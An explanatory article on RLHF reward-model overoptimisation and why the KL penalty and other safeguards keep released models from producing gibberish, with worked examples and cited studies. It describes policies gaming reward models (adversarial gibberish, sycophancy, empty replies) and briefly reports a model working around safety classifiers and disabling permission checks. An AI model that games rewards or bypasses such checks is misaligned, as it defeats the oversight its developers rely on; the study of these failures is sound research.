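# Why production RLHF rarely yields degenerate text: weighing the KL penalty against other safeguards

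## What is degenerate RLHF output, and what might prevent it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. It suits tasks where a good response is easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as summarising a letter or answering a question tactfully. People compare pairs of responses, a second neural network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model trains to get high scores from that network. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

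The scoring network only approximates human judgement, and it can give a high score to text that any reader would reject. A model trained to get high scores should therefore sometimes produce such text, but released chat models rarely do. The standard explanation is the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Developers also take several other measures that could have the same effect, often in the same project, so it is hard to tell which of them is responsible.

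### The training pipeline

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the process into three steps. It starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from the internet. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, one such model in the book supplies the right name and then drifts into calendar facts and scraps of web pages. Supervised fine-tuning corrects most of this. Developers collect good responses to many prompts and train the model to predict them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The resulting model replies in readable prose and usually also serves as the reference model, which developers use to measure how much later training changes the model.

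The second step is to collect human comparisons and train a reward model on them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this at OpenAI for summaries of posts on the website Reddit. Hired labellers saw a post with two summaries and picked the better one, and the published dataset holds 64,832 such choices. A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

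P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model gives two responses the same score, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 percent. The loss for a single comparison is −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ), where r is the score for a response to prompt x and σ is the logistic function. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. The loss depends only on score differences, so the zero point is arbitrary. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" sets it so that the human-written summaries in its data average zero.

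This loss constrains the reward model only on the kinds of response that labellers compared. The OpenAI reward models were good at scoring ordinary summaries. The larger one scored human-written summaries higher than copies with the people's roles swapped 97.2 percent of the time. But a score for text unlike anything in the comparisons is an extrapolation, and nothing in the loss keeps it low.

In the third step, the language model becomes the policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The summarisation project ran a million such episodes, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a companion article to the paper. Developers now use RLHF as one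 stage of post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### The KL penalty

Most developers do not let the policy train on the reward model's score alone. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model. The policy then trains to maximise the penalised reward

J(π) = E( r(x, y) ) − β · E( log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) )

where E is an average over responses that the policy itself generates. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the policy favours text that the reference model would hardly ever produce. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets how many points of reward each nat costs. To estimate the divergence, developers sample a response, compute its log-probability under both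 models and subtract.

Suppose the policy produces some response a million times as often as the reference model would, a difference in log-probability of 13.8. With the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used for their final policies, the KL penalty lowers that response's reward by 0.69 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.69-point lead gives a response two-to-one odds of being preferred in a comparison. A large enough error in the reward model can therefore outweigh the penalty.

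Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including the KL term. It encourages the policy to keep exploring when it might otherwise collapse onto one kind of output, and it keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI applied the pipeline to a general assistant, InstructGPT, with the penalty at every token "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL term as of 2026.

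### Degenerate output and fluent exploits

The precise meaning of overoptimisation owes much to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels are expensive, so the paper uses a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, trains a second reward model on its labels, and optimises a policy against the second model. The second model's score is the proxy reward, and the gold-standard model's score is the gold reward. Overoptimisation is further training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimised policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't quite match the intended target.

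RLHF can produce two different kinds of bad text. Degenerate output is text that a reader immediately recognises as broken: gibberish, endless repetition, stray symbols, or a reply that switches language for no reason. It is called adversarial text when the reward model gives it a high score. A fluent exploit is readable text that the reward model overrates, for instance because it is long or flattering. OpenAI's summarisation reward models had a weakness that could lead to such an exploit. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6 percent of the time, whereas people preferred it 76.4 percent of the time.

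Fluent exploits do reach the public. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the cause to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score responses higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

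The question here is only why degenerate output is rare, and evidence about fluent exploits does not necessarily bear on it. A reference model assigns a fairly ordinary probability to a flattering or long-winded reply, so a policy can drift towards such replies with only a small increase in KL divergence. The reference model would almost never write gibberish. Human readers may also like flattery and miss a verbal tic, but they can spot a page of symbols without training. A safeguard could therefore prevent gibberish while doing almost nothing to reduce padding.

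### The over-optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model at different values of β, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Small changes in β had a large effect on the KL divergence, which was 3.8 nats at a β of 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05. The policy they optimised hardest reached about 250 nats.

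Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

In one post, a 28-year-old man in San Jose asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The summaries from the supervised model and a moderately optimised policy both state his question in a plain sentence. The summary from the policy at 250 nats begins: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It continues with a misspelled complaint about his fitness and ends with an obscene plea for a change of policy. The man was not putting anything off, and he did not mention a policy.

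The paper's appendix shows eight summaries from this policy, on subjects including a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and old scars. All eight contain a triple question mark, the same misspelled phrase about negative effects and the abbreviation "pls", and seven ask for help. The policy apparently learned a template that scored well whatever the post was about.

A divergence of 250 nats is very large for texts this short. The summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so that is more than 5 nats per token. On average (geometric mean), the policy gave each token it produced about 180 times the probability that the reference model gave it. For the project's two final policies, at 14 and 18 nats, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.4.

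The example is fairly mild gibberish. Most of the words are real, and a patient reader can work out roughly what each post was about. It still meets the definition, since no reader would take it for a competent summary. Stiennon and colleagues report scores and preferences only for whole policies, so the paper doesn't show what reward the gymnastics summary earned or how a labeller rated it.

The same team also used the same method to produce policies that worked. Labellers preferred the larger final policy's summaries to human-written ones about 70 percent of the time. Two safeguards had changed together, so the whole difference can't safely be attributed to KL divergence. KL divergence was more than ten times smaller, and the final policies also trained against a newer reward model, whose data included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies optimised against the old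 one.

### Why the rarity needs explaining

Lambert calls reinforcement learning a very strong optimiser that extracts every available increase in reward, including increases that correspond to nothing a user would value. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed that top-ranked reward models can score gibberish above good answers, although random gibberish scores low. Yet users of released chat models seldom see anything like the gymnastics summary. There are five proposed explanations.

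- The KL penalty makes gibberish expensive, because the reference model gives it a minute probability.
- Training is limited: developers stop after a certain amount of reinforcement learning, before the policy has moved far enough to find adversarial text.
- Reward-model retraining closes gaps as they open, because labellers compare the current policy's responses and a new reward model learns from their verdicts.
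- An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so that text which exploits an error in one may still get a low score from the others.
- Human choice of checkpoints keeps broken models in the laboratory, because developers read samples from saved copies of the policy and release a copy that reads well.

These explanations can all be true together, and some overlap. For example, a short run and a strong penalty both keep the policy near the reference model, so a small final KL divergence alone does not show which was responsible. Human choice of checkpoints differs from the others because it does not change the training run. If it is the main safeguard, degenerate policies may be fairly common inside companies and rare only among the models they publish. Ablation experiments can separate the explanations by removing or weakening one component and leaving the rest unchanged.

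The answer matters most for models that developers have yet to train. A safeguard that worked in the past protects a later system only if it is still present and strong enough for the optimisation that developers now apply. Developers can also weaken it unintentionally. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI concluded that its main reward signal had been limiting flattery, and that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, had together weakened that signal's influence.

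## How rare is degenerate text in practice?

Someone who uses a released chat model every day may never see a page of gibberish, which could have any of three explanations. The policy may never have written gibberish during training. It may have written some until the developers fixed the problem by changing the reward, the data or a setting. Or the developers may have abandoned a failed training run and released a model from another.

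Public evidence about degenerate text comes mostly from the models that companies chose to release, so it rarely shows whether a company's policies never wrote gibberish or whether staff read samples and caught the bad runs. The KL penalty could explain only the first case. If a company trains ten policies, finds gibberish in four and releases one of the other six, its users see what they would have seen if all ten had been clean.

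Gibberish does sometimes arise. Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimised policy wrote it, though they were deliberately testing how far they could push optimisation. A milder case arose in ordinary development. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its R1 reasoning models, describes two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, DeepSeek sampled responses at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how often a model picks improbable tokens). It lowered the temperature to 0.7 in the second because higher values led to incoherent text. DeepSeek attributes the incoherence to the temperature, so it is not evidence of a policy exploiting a reward model.

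Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that reward models score highly, so reward models can't be relied on to prevent degenerate text without other safeguards. A policy could find this high-scoring gibberish, but it is unlikely to do so by producing arbitrary nonsense, which lowers the reward.

### Measured rates

Everyday experience puts only a loose limit on how often a model produces degenerate text. A reader who sees 300 clean responses in a row can rule out a rate above 1 percent with roughly 95 percent confidence, because at a 1 percent rate such a run would have about a 5 percent chance of occurring. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the reader would need about 30,000 clean responses in a row.

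Better figures might appear in system cards, the long reports that developers publish alongside new models. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June and another *System Card* (2026) for versions 5.1 in September. Their tables of contents list evaluations of hacking skill, honesty, flawed reporting and much else, but neither has a heading for repetition, language mixing or broken text. Anthropic does monitor very rare behaviour. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. The missing heading could mean that degenerate text is too rare to deserve one, or that the company doesn't regard it as a safety matter.

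Researchers have more closely measured one mild kind of broken text, replies that slip into a language nobody asked for. *SASFT* (2025) tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families on prompts in six languages, all calling for answers without Chinese. Chinese still appeared across the model families, most often in Thai and Arabic responses. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact rates for two Qwen3 models, counting every response that contains any text in the unwanted language, even a single word. The ranges below cover training sets of 110,000 and 210,000 examples.

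| Unwanted language | Qwen3-1.7B, share of responses | Qwen3-8B, share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.68–0.81% | 0.83–0.96% |
| Korean | 0.23–0.36% | 0.25–0.43% |
| Russian | 0.19% | 0.16–0.17% |

The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning to Qwen's pretrained models themselves rather than using the chat models its developers released, so the figures are limited evidence about products. They are still useful because no reward model contributed to the stray words. When the researchers added reinforcement learning, the rates stayed level or fell.

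Other evidence is descriptive. *OLA* (2026) found that in some replies to prompts mixing Korean and English, Chinese or Cyrillic script appeared mid-response without interrupting the meaning. Qwen 2.5 did this more than the other models compared.

Endless repetition, or looping, also begins before reinforcement learning. In *Qwen-Scope*, researchers trained three Qwen3 models and tracked the share of looping responses on about 10,000 held-out prompts. All three models already looped sometimes after supervised fine-tuning, and ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the problem only modestly. The researchers suggest that loops are so rare among the policy's samples that training seldom has one to penalise. When they amplified an internal feature linked to repetition to add one loop-prone response to each group of samples, the looping rate fell quickly in all three models.

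Reinforcement learning acts only on responses that the policy samples, so a policy that never writes high-scoring gibberish is never rewarded for it. The rarity of such adversarial text at the start of training could therefore help keep it rare.

Pretrained language models sometimes produce broken text, so a released model that occasionally loops or inserts a Chinese word has not necessarily exploited a reward model. None of these measurements includes a reward model's score for the broken text.

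### Reasoning that nobody grades for readability

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often reward only the answer, so the chain of thought shows what can happen to text when reinforcement learning doesn't directly reward readability.

DeepSeek trained one such model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer, which a program could check, and to placing the reasoning between the right tags. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, average accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reasoning was hard to read and occasionally combined English and Chinese in a single chain. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the pretrained model, which had learned from text in many languages, especially those two.

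For R1, the successor, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

An English chain of 400 words with 40 of them in Chinese gets 0.9, and an all-English chain gets 1. The training program adds this number directly to the rest of the reward. In an ablation, the extra term slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek accepted the drop because people find the resulting text more readable. The formula tests readability only by the share of words in English, so a chain that repeated one English word 400 times would also get 1.

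Later models show the same kind of drift at different rates. Commenters on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, quote OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that 0.55 percent of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they appeared more often when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

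OpenAI's earlier model o3 wrote stranger things, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One commenter cites a paper on scheming in which o3 favoured odd words such as "overshadow", which it used up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web text does. Commenters disagree about why. One who worked on that paper thinks most of the pointless repetition came from safety training that OpenAI applied after the main reinforcement learning, and that the reinforcement learning itself caused only the gradual shifts in what words meant. Another thinks o3 is an outlier and finds the reasoning of DeepSeek, Qwen and other models much closer to ordinary English. This commenter also doubts the results of Arun Jose's 2025 paper, which found illegible reasoning in DeepSeek and Qwen models. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because OpenAI has published few full transcripts from its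 newer models.

The post tests DeepSeek V3.2 on logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model's chains of thought became terser as they went on, dropping verbs and spaces and occasionally including a Chinese phrase. This shorthand saved no tokens, which is evidence against the idea that DeepSeek's length penalty had taught the model a compressed code. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the words written out took 89. Some stray Chinese in models' reasoning contained an error people make on phonetic keyboards, confusing two characters that sound the same. The post's author concludes that the models were imitating hurried human notes. If so, a reference model would not assign this text an especially low probability, and a KL penalty would do little to discourage it.

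Two other studies from 2026 tested whether reasoning is useful to a reader. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only the final answer. They removed the answer from each chain of thought and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. If the second model reached the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. They also cut chains short at successive points to measure how much the answer depended on the remaining text, and that dependence fell on 19 tasks. On a matrix puzzle, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with the steps missing, which is vague but not gibberish.

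In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) collected 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models and gave weaker models incomplete versions to finish. Chains from the best-performing models and the most efficient ones helped the weaker models least. A chain can fail this test because it skips steps that a stronger model does not need, so a low result does not necessarily mean the text is broken. Similarly, Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of its earlier models, with more jargon, but this does not necessarily mean the text is broken either.

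All this is weak evidence about the exploitation of reward models. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and deliberately kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because it had found that policies exploit them in long runs. The reward neither favoured nor penalised mixing languages, though mixing may have helped slightly, since the consistency reward lowered performance. When a policy exploits a reward model, the broken text itself earns a high score, so training pushes the policy towards it. Readability can decline without that push, simply because nothing rewards it, so its rate of decline is no guide to how often a policy will find adversarial text.

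The contrast between chat and reasoning training suggests that the reward model may help keep ordinary chat answers readable, because it evaluates each answer in full and gives most nonsense a low score. A policy could also exploit the reward model, however. The comparison is loose, because the two kinds of training also differ in their tasks and text length.

### Why a falling gold reward is ambiguous

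In controlled experiments on overoptimisation, researchers report the bad policies along with the good ones, so failed runs are not missing from the results. But most of these experiments report the gold reward, not how often the text is gibberish. When the gold reward falls, the text may have turned into gibberish, or it may only have become longer, duller or less accurate.

Average gold reward doesn't measure how often a policy produces gibberish. Suppose that all of a policy's responses have the same gold reward before further training. In one run, every response loses 1 point. In another, 95 percent of responses are unchanged and the other 5 percent turn into gibberish that scores 20 points lower. The average gold reward falls by 1 point in both runs.

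Comparisons with the earlier policy can mislead even more. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the policy whose responses each lost a point would win 27 percent of these comparisons. The policy that writes gibberish one time in twenty would look better, winning 47.5 percent, because most of its responses are unchanged.

The gold reward may also miss degenerate text when it comes from a neural network, as it did for Gao and colleagues. That network also learned from ordinary responses, so its score for gibberish is an extrapolation too. If it makes the same error as the proxy, a policy could write adversarial text that human judges would catch but that doesn't lower the gold reward.

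Researchers could close much of the gap by reporting the share of responses that a reader calls broken, or by printing samples. A reader of the gymnastics summary can see at once what kind of failure it is. Automatic checks are less reliable. Measuring the text's probability under an independent language model should catch stray symbols but can miss loops, because repeated text is easy to predict.

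The ambiguity limits what we can conclude from an ablation. If a larger β or an ensemble keeps the gold reward from falling, it has reduced overoptimisation in that experiment. It has also prevented gibberish only if the policy was producing gibberish without it.

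## Can a KL penalty rule out gibberish in theory?

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Computing it in full is infeasible because it would require listing every possible response, but its form shows what an ideally trained policy would do. A KL penalty can make any given piece of gibberish extremely rare if β is large enough relative to the reward model's errors. It cannot make gibberish impossible, and it is much less effective against some kinds of broken text than others.

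### The optimum of the penalised objective

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. The task is to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to one and maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sums run over all possible responses y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. It adds a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to one, and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

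r(y) − β( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. When β is 1, an extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by 2.7. When β is 0.05, the same point multiplies it by almost 500 million.

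Without a penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring response, or a mixture of responses that tie for first. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. A policy that collapsed onto an excellent answer would be monotonous but readable, but with a flawed reward model the top-scoring response may be gibberish. Under one top-ranked reward model, the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found averaged 43.78 points, while answers from GPT-5 averaged 17.48.

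A KL penalty makes gibberish less likely but doesn't rule it out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty excludes only responses to which the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero. Language models normally give every token a probability above zero, so every string of tokens also has a nonzero probability under the optimal policy.

### The optimum as Bayesian updating

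Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. If r is the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive and β is 1, the optimal policy produces the same distribution as sampling from the reference model and keeping each response with that probability. Because this filter only selects among the reference model's responses, its output is about as fluent and varied as the reference model's.

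Korbak and colleagues credit the KL term, rather than reward maximisation, with the success of RLHF. They argue that reinforcement learning without the term leads to degeneration, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. This explains well why text stays fluent when the reward model's scores are sound. But if the reward model mistakenly scores gibberish highly enough, that score will outweigh any nonzero probability the original model gave it, however small. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation "a last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can move but does not correct the reward model.

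The benefit also depends on β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when β is small, the optimum itself is nearly collapsed. At a β of 0.001, a reward lead of 0.01 points multiplies one response's odds against another by about 22,000. A KL term that weak would preserve little of the reference model's variety, even if training worked perfectly.

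### When gibberish beats a good answer

The constant Z cancels when we compare two responses. For a piece of gibberish g and a good answer a,

π*(g) / π*(a) = ( π₀(g) / π₀(a) ) · exp( ( r(g) − r(a) ) / β )

The gibberish is the more probable of the two whenever

β < ( r(g) − r(a) ) / ( log π₀(a) − log π₀(g) )

The numerator is how much more reward the gibberish gets than the good answer, and the denominator is how much lower its log probability is under the reference model, in nats.

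Suppose a 20-token string of gibberish adds 10 nats per token to the KL term, or 200 nats in all. If the reward model scores it 10 points above the good answer, the gibberish has the higher penalized reward whenever β is below 10/200 = 0.05. The change around this threshold is abrupt. At a β of 0.06, the good answer is about 300 trillion times more probable than the gibberish, while at 0.04 the gibberish is more probable by an even larger factor.

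Under the reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, random gibberish scored about 21 points below GPT-5's answers. Lowering the penalty's weight, β, therefore makes the optimal policy even less likely to write gibberish, so the penalty is needed only against adversarial text.

The penalty can rule out longer gibberish more easily. At the same 10 nats a token, a 2,000-token response totals 20,000 nats, so with the same 10-point lead the threshold falls to 0.0005. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish had a larger lead, about 26 points, and was up to 2,048 tokens long. At that length and 10 nats a token, its threshold would be about 0.0013. However, these calculations assume that the whole response must be gibberish to earn its score. If 20 tokens of gibberish at the end of a long, sensible answer were enough to add 10 points, they would still total 200 nats and the threshold would still be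 0.05.

Length also adds less to the KL penalty when the text repeats itself, because a language model assigns higher probability to text it has already seen in the context. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested this by feeding a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times. After a single repetition, more than 90 percent of the sentence's tokens had become more probable, even when the sentence consisted of random words. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions and then levelled off. The effect was stronger for ordinary sentences than for random ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports the same tendency in models of up to 30 billion parameters.

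Suppose the 2,000-token response repeats one 20-token string. The first copy adds 200 nats to the KL divergence. If each later token adds only 0.1 nats, the remaining 1,980 tokens add 198 nats, and the threshold is 10/398, or about 0.025. That is 50 times the threshold for 2,000 tokens of fresh gibberish. The 0.1 nats is illustrative, since the real value depends on the string and the reference model.

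There are many possible good responses and many possible broken ones, so how often the policy writes broken text depends on the total probability of each group, not just on how two individual responses compare. The supervised Qwen3 models discussed earlier put Chinese words into almost 1 percent of responses that should have had none. A group with a reference probability of 1 percent is only 4.6 nats less likely than all other responses combined. At a β of 0.05, a reward lead of 0.23 points would raise its share to half of all responses. The KL penalty therefore offers almost no protection against stray foreign words. If they stay rare at the optimum, it is because the reward model does not score them higher.

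All of these thresholds depend on the scale of the reward. If a developer multiplies every score by 10, β must also rise tenfold to leave the optimum unchanged. A β of 0.05 may therefore constrain the policy tightly with one reward model and only loosely with another.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In the examples so far, the reward lead was a fixed number. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when the reward model's errors have no upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true value and X is the reward model's error.

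Their results depend on how quickly extreme scores become rare among the reference model's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Personal wealth is a standard example. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, this probability shrinks at least exponentially fast.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To build it, pick a very high score t and raise the probability of responses that score above t to c/t. The policy then hits a jackpot of at least t points a fraction c/t of the time, which adds at least about c points to its average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

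(c/t) · log( (c/t) / p(t) )

where p(t) is the reference model's own probability of scoring above t.

Suppose we want to gain c = 10 points. If p(t) is 1/t² and t is a million, the policy writes a jackpot response once in 100,000 attempts and its KL divergence is less than 0.0002 nats. If p(t) shrinks exponentially, as e^(−t), the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, even when t is very large. In the heavy-tailed case, the constant Z is infinite, so the formula for the optimum breaks down. A larger β does not help, because a rarer jackpot can always give the same gain with a smaller KL divergence.

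If the true value V is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero also keeps the policy's average V close to the reference model's. The policy then gets a huge proxy reward while its responses are, on average, no better than before. This is catastrophic in the sense that optimisation has achieved nothing, but it need not mean that users often see gibberish. Even if every jackpot response in the example were gibberish, they would make up only one in 100,000 of the responses users see.

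Training would first have to find the outputs with extreme scores. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post that presents the same argument, a reader objected that developers could easily spot such scores as outliers. The reply agreed and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in the post's claim about detection, but maintained the concern for future training methods that are harder to observe.

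The light-tailed result is much more encouraging. If V and X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then the true value at the optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. This would mean that developers could safely weaken the penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that further optimisation eventually lowers the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and true value are not independent in practice.

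They give a simple example of how the result can fail when the reward model's error depends on true value. Suppose true value follows a normal distribution centred on zero, and the reward model makes large errors only on responses whose true value lies between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then picks out mediocre responses with large errors, so true value stays in that range. Adversarial text is a more extreme case, because a large positive error coincides with a true value near the bottom of the scale. The 20-token example has no heavy tail, yet the penalised objective still favours gibberish when β is too low. Light tails are therefore not enough to rule out gibberish.

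### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous but still consistent with a light tail.

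Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring strings by repeatedly swapping tokens. Their best 133-token string scored 2.24, while the chat model's texts averaged 0.33. The string's log-probability under the chat model was −1,339.7, or about −10 nats per token. A policy that wrote this string 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points. With the same KL divergence, a policy could gain far more by writing only the top-scoring 1 in roughly 600,000 of the chat model's ordinary responses.

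For this string and this reward model, a KL penalty works very well. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the limited search could have missed higher scores. Zhang and colleagues later attacked a different reward model and found gibberish with a lead of 26 points, compared with 2 here. Neither result shows how high the best possible gibberish would score.

In a later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues observe that open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They created heavy tails artificially by raising a proxy reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping each score's sign. Under the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The order of the responses stays the same, so a reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two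 responses does not show how heavy its tails are.

They then trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters at a β of 1. With a KL penalty and the altered scores, the gold reward first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. With penalties based on Rényi divergence, which punish large increases in a response's probability more heavily, the gold reward rose and levelled off. The results fit the theory, but the strength of the penalty changed along with its type. Raising scores to a high power makes large rewards bigger relative to β, and the Rényi divergences they used are never smaller than the KL divergence. The experiment also does not show whether the text became gibberish, because it measured gold reward.

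Kwa and colleagues suggest bounding the reward as one remedy, and this does lead to a guarantee. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by R, the formula for the optimum implies that

(gibberish rate of the optimal policy) ≤ (gibberish rate of the reference model) · exp( R / β )

Suppose R is 10, β is 1 and the reference model writes gibberish once in a trillion responses. The optimal policy then writes it at most about once in 45 million. If β is 0.05 instead, the right-hand side is far above one, so the inequality no longer limits how often the policy writes gibberish.

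### Odd behaviour close to the reference model

So far we have assumed that gibberish adds hundreds of nats to the KL divergence from the reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that some behaviour no person would show can add much less. The reference model only approximates the people whose writing it learned from. If people never do something, but the reference model and the policy both do it 1 percent of the time, the policy can have a KL divergence of zero from the reference model and an infinite one from the people.

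Their main theorem concerns an idealised reference model that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its training data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program, there is a longer one that behaves identically until a new kind of event occurs and then switches to reward-seeking behaviour. The two programs make the same predictions about everything that has happened so far, so no amount of past data favours the shorter one. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. A policy that switches to the reward-seeking behaviour after the event therefore adds at most about 14 nats to the total KL penalty, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making simple new events harder to find, and that happens extremely slowly.

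Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral itself played the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies were. They first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the policy never learned. They then switched to a strict KL limit of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

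With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student also replied with silence, which the classifier rated as neutral, giving 0.5 points each time. The first few empty replies accounted for most of the KL divergence. After that, silence was the expected continuation and added almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy moved in the same direction with moderate success. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations, although the limit per token was tighter. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 89 percent of comparisons.

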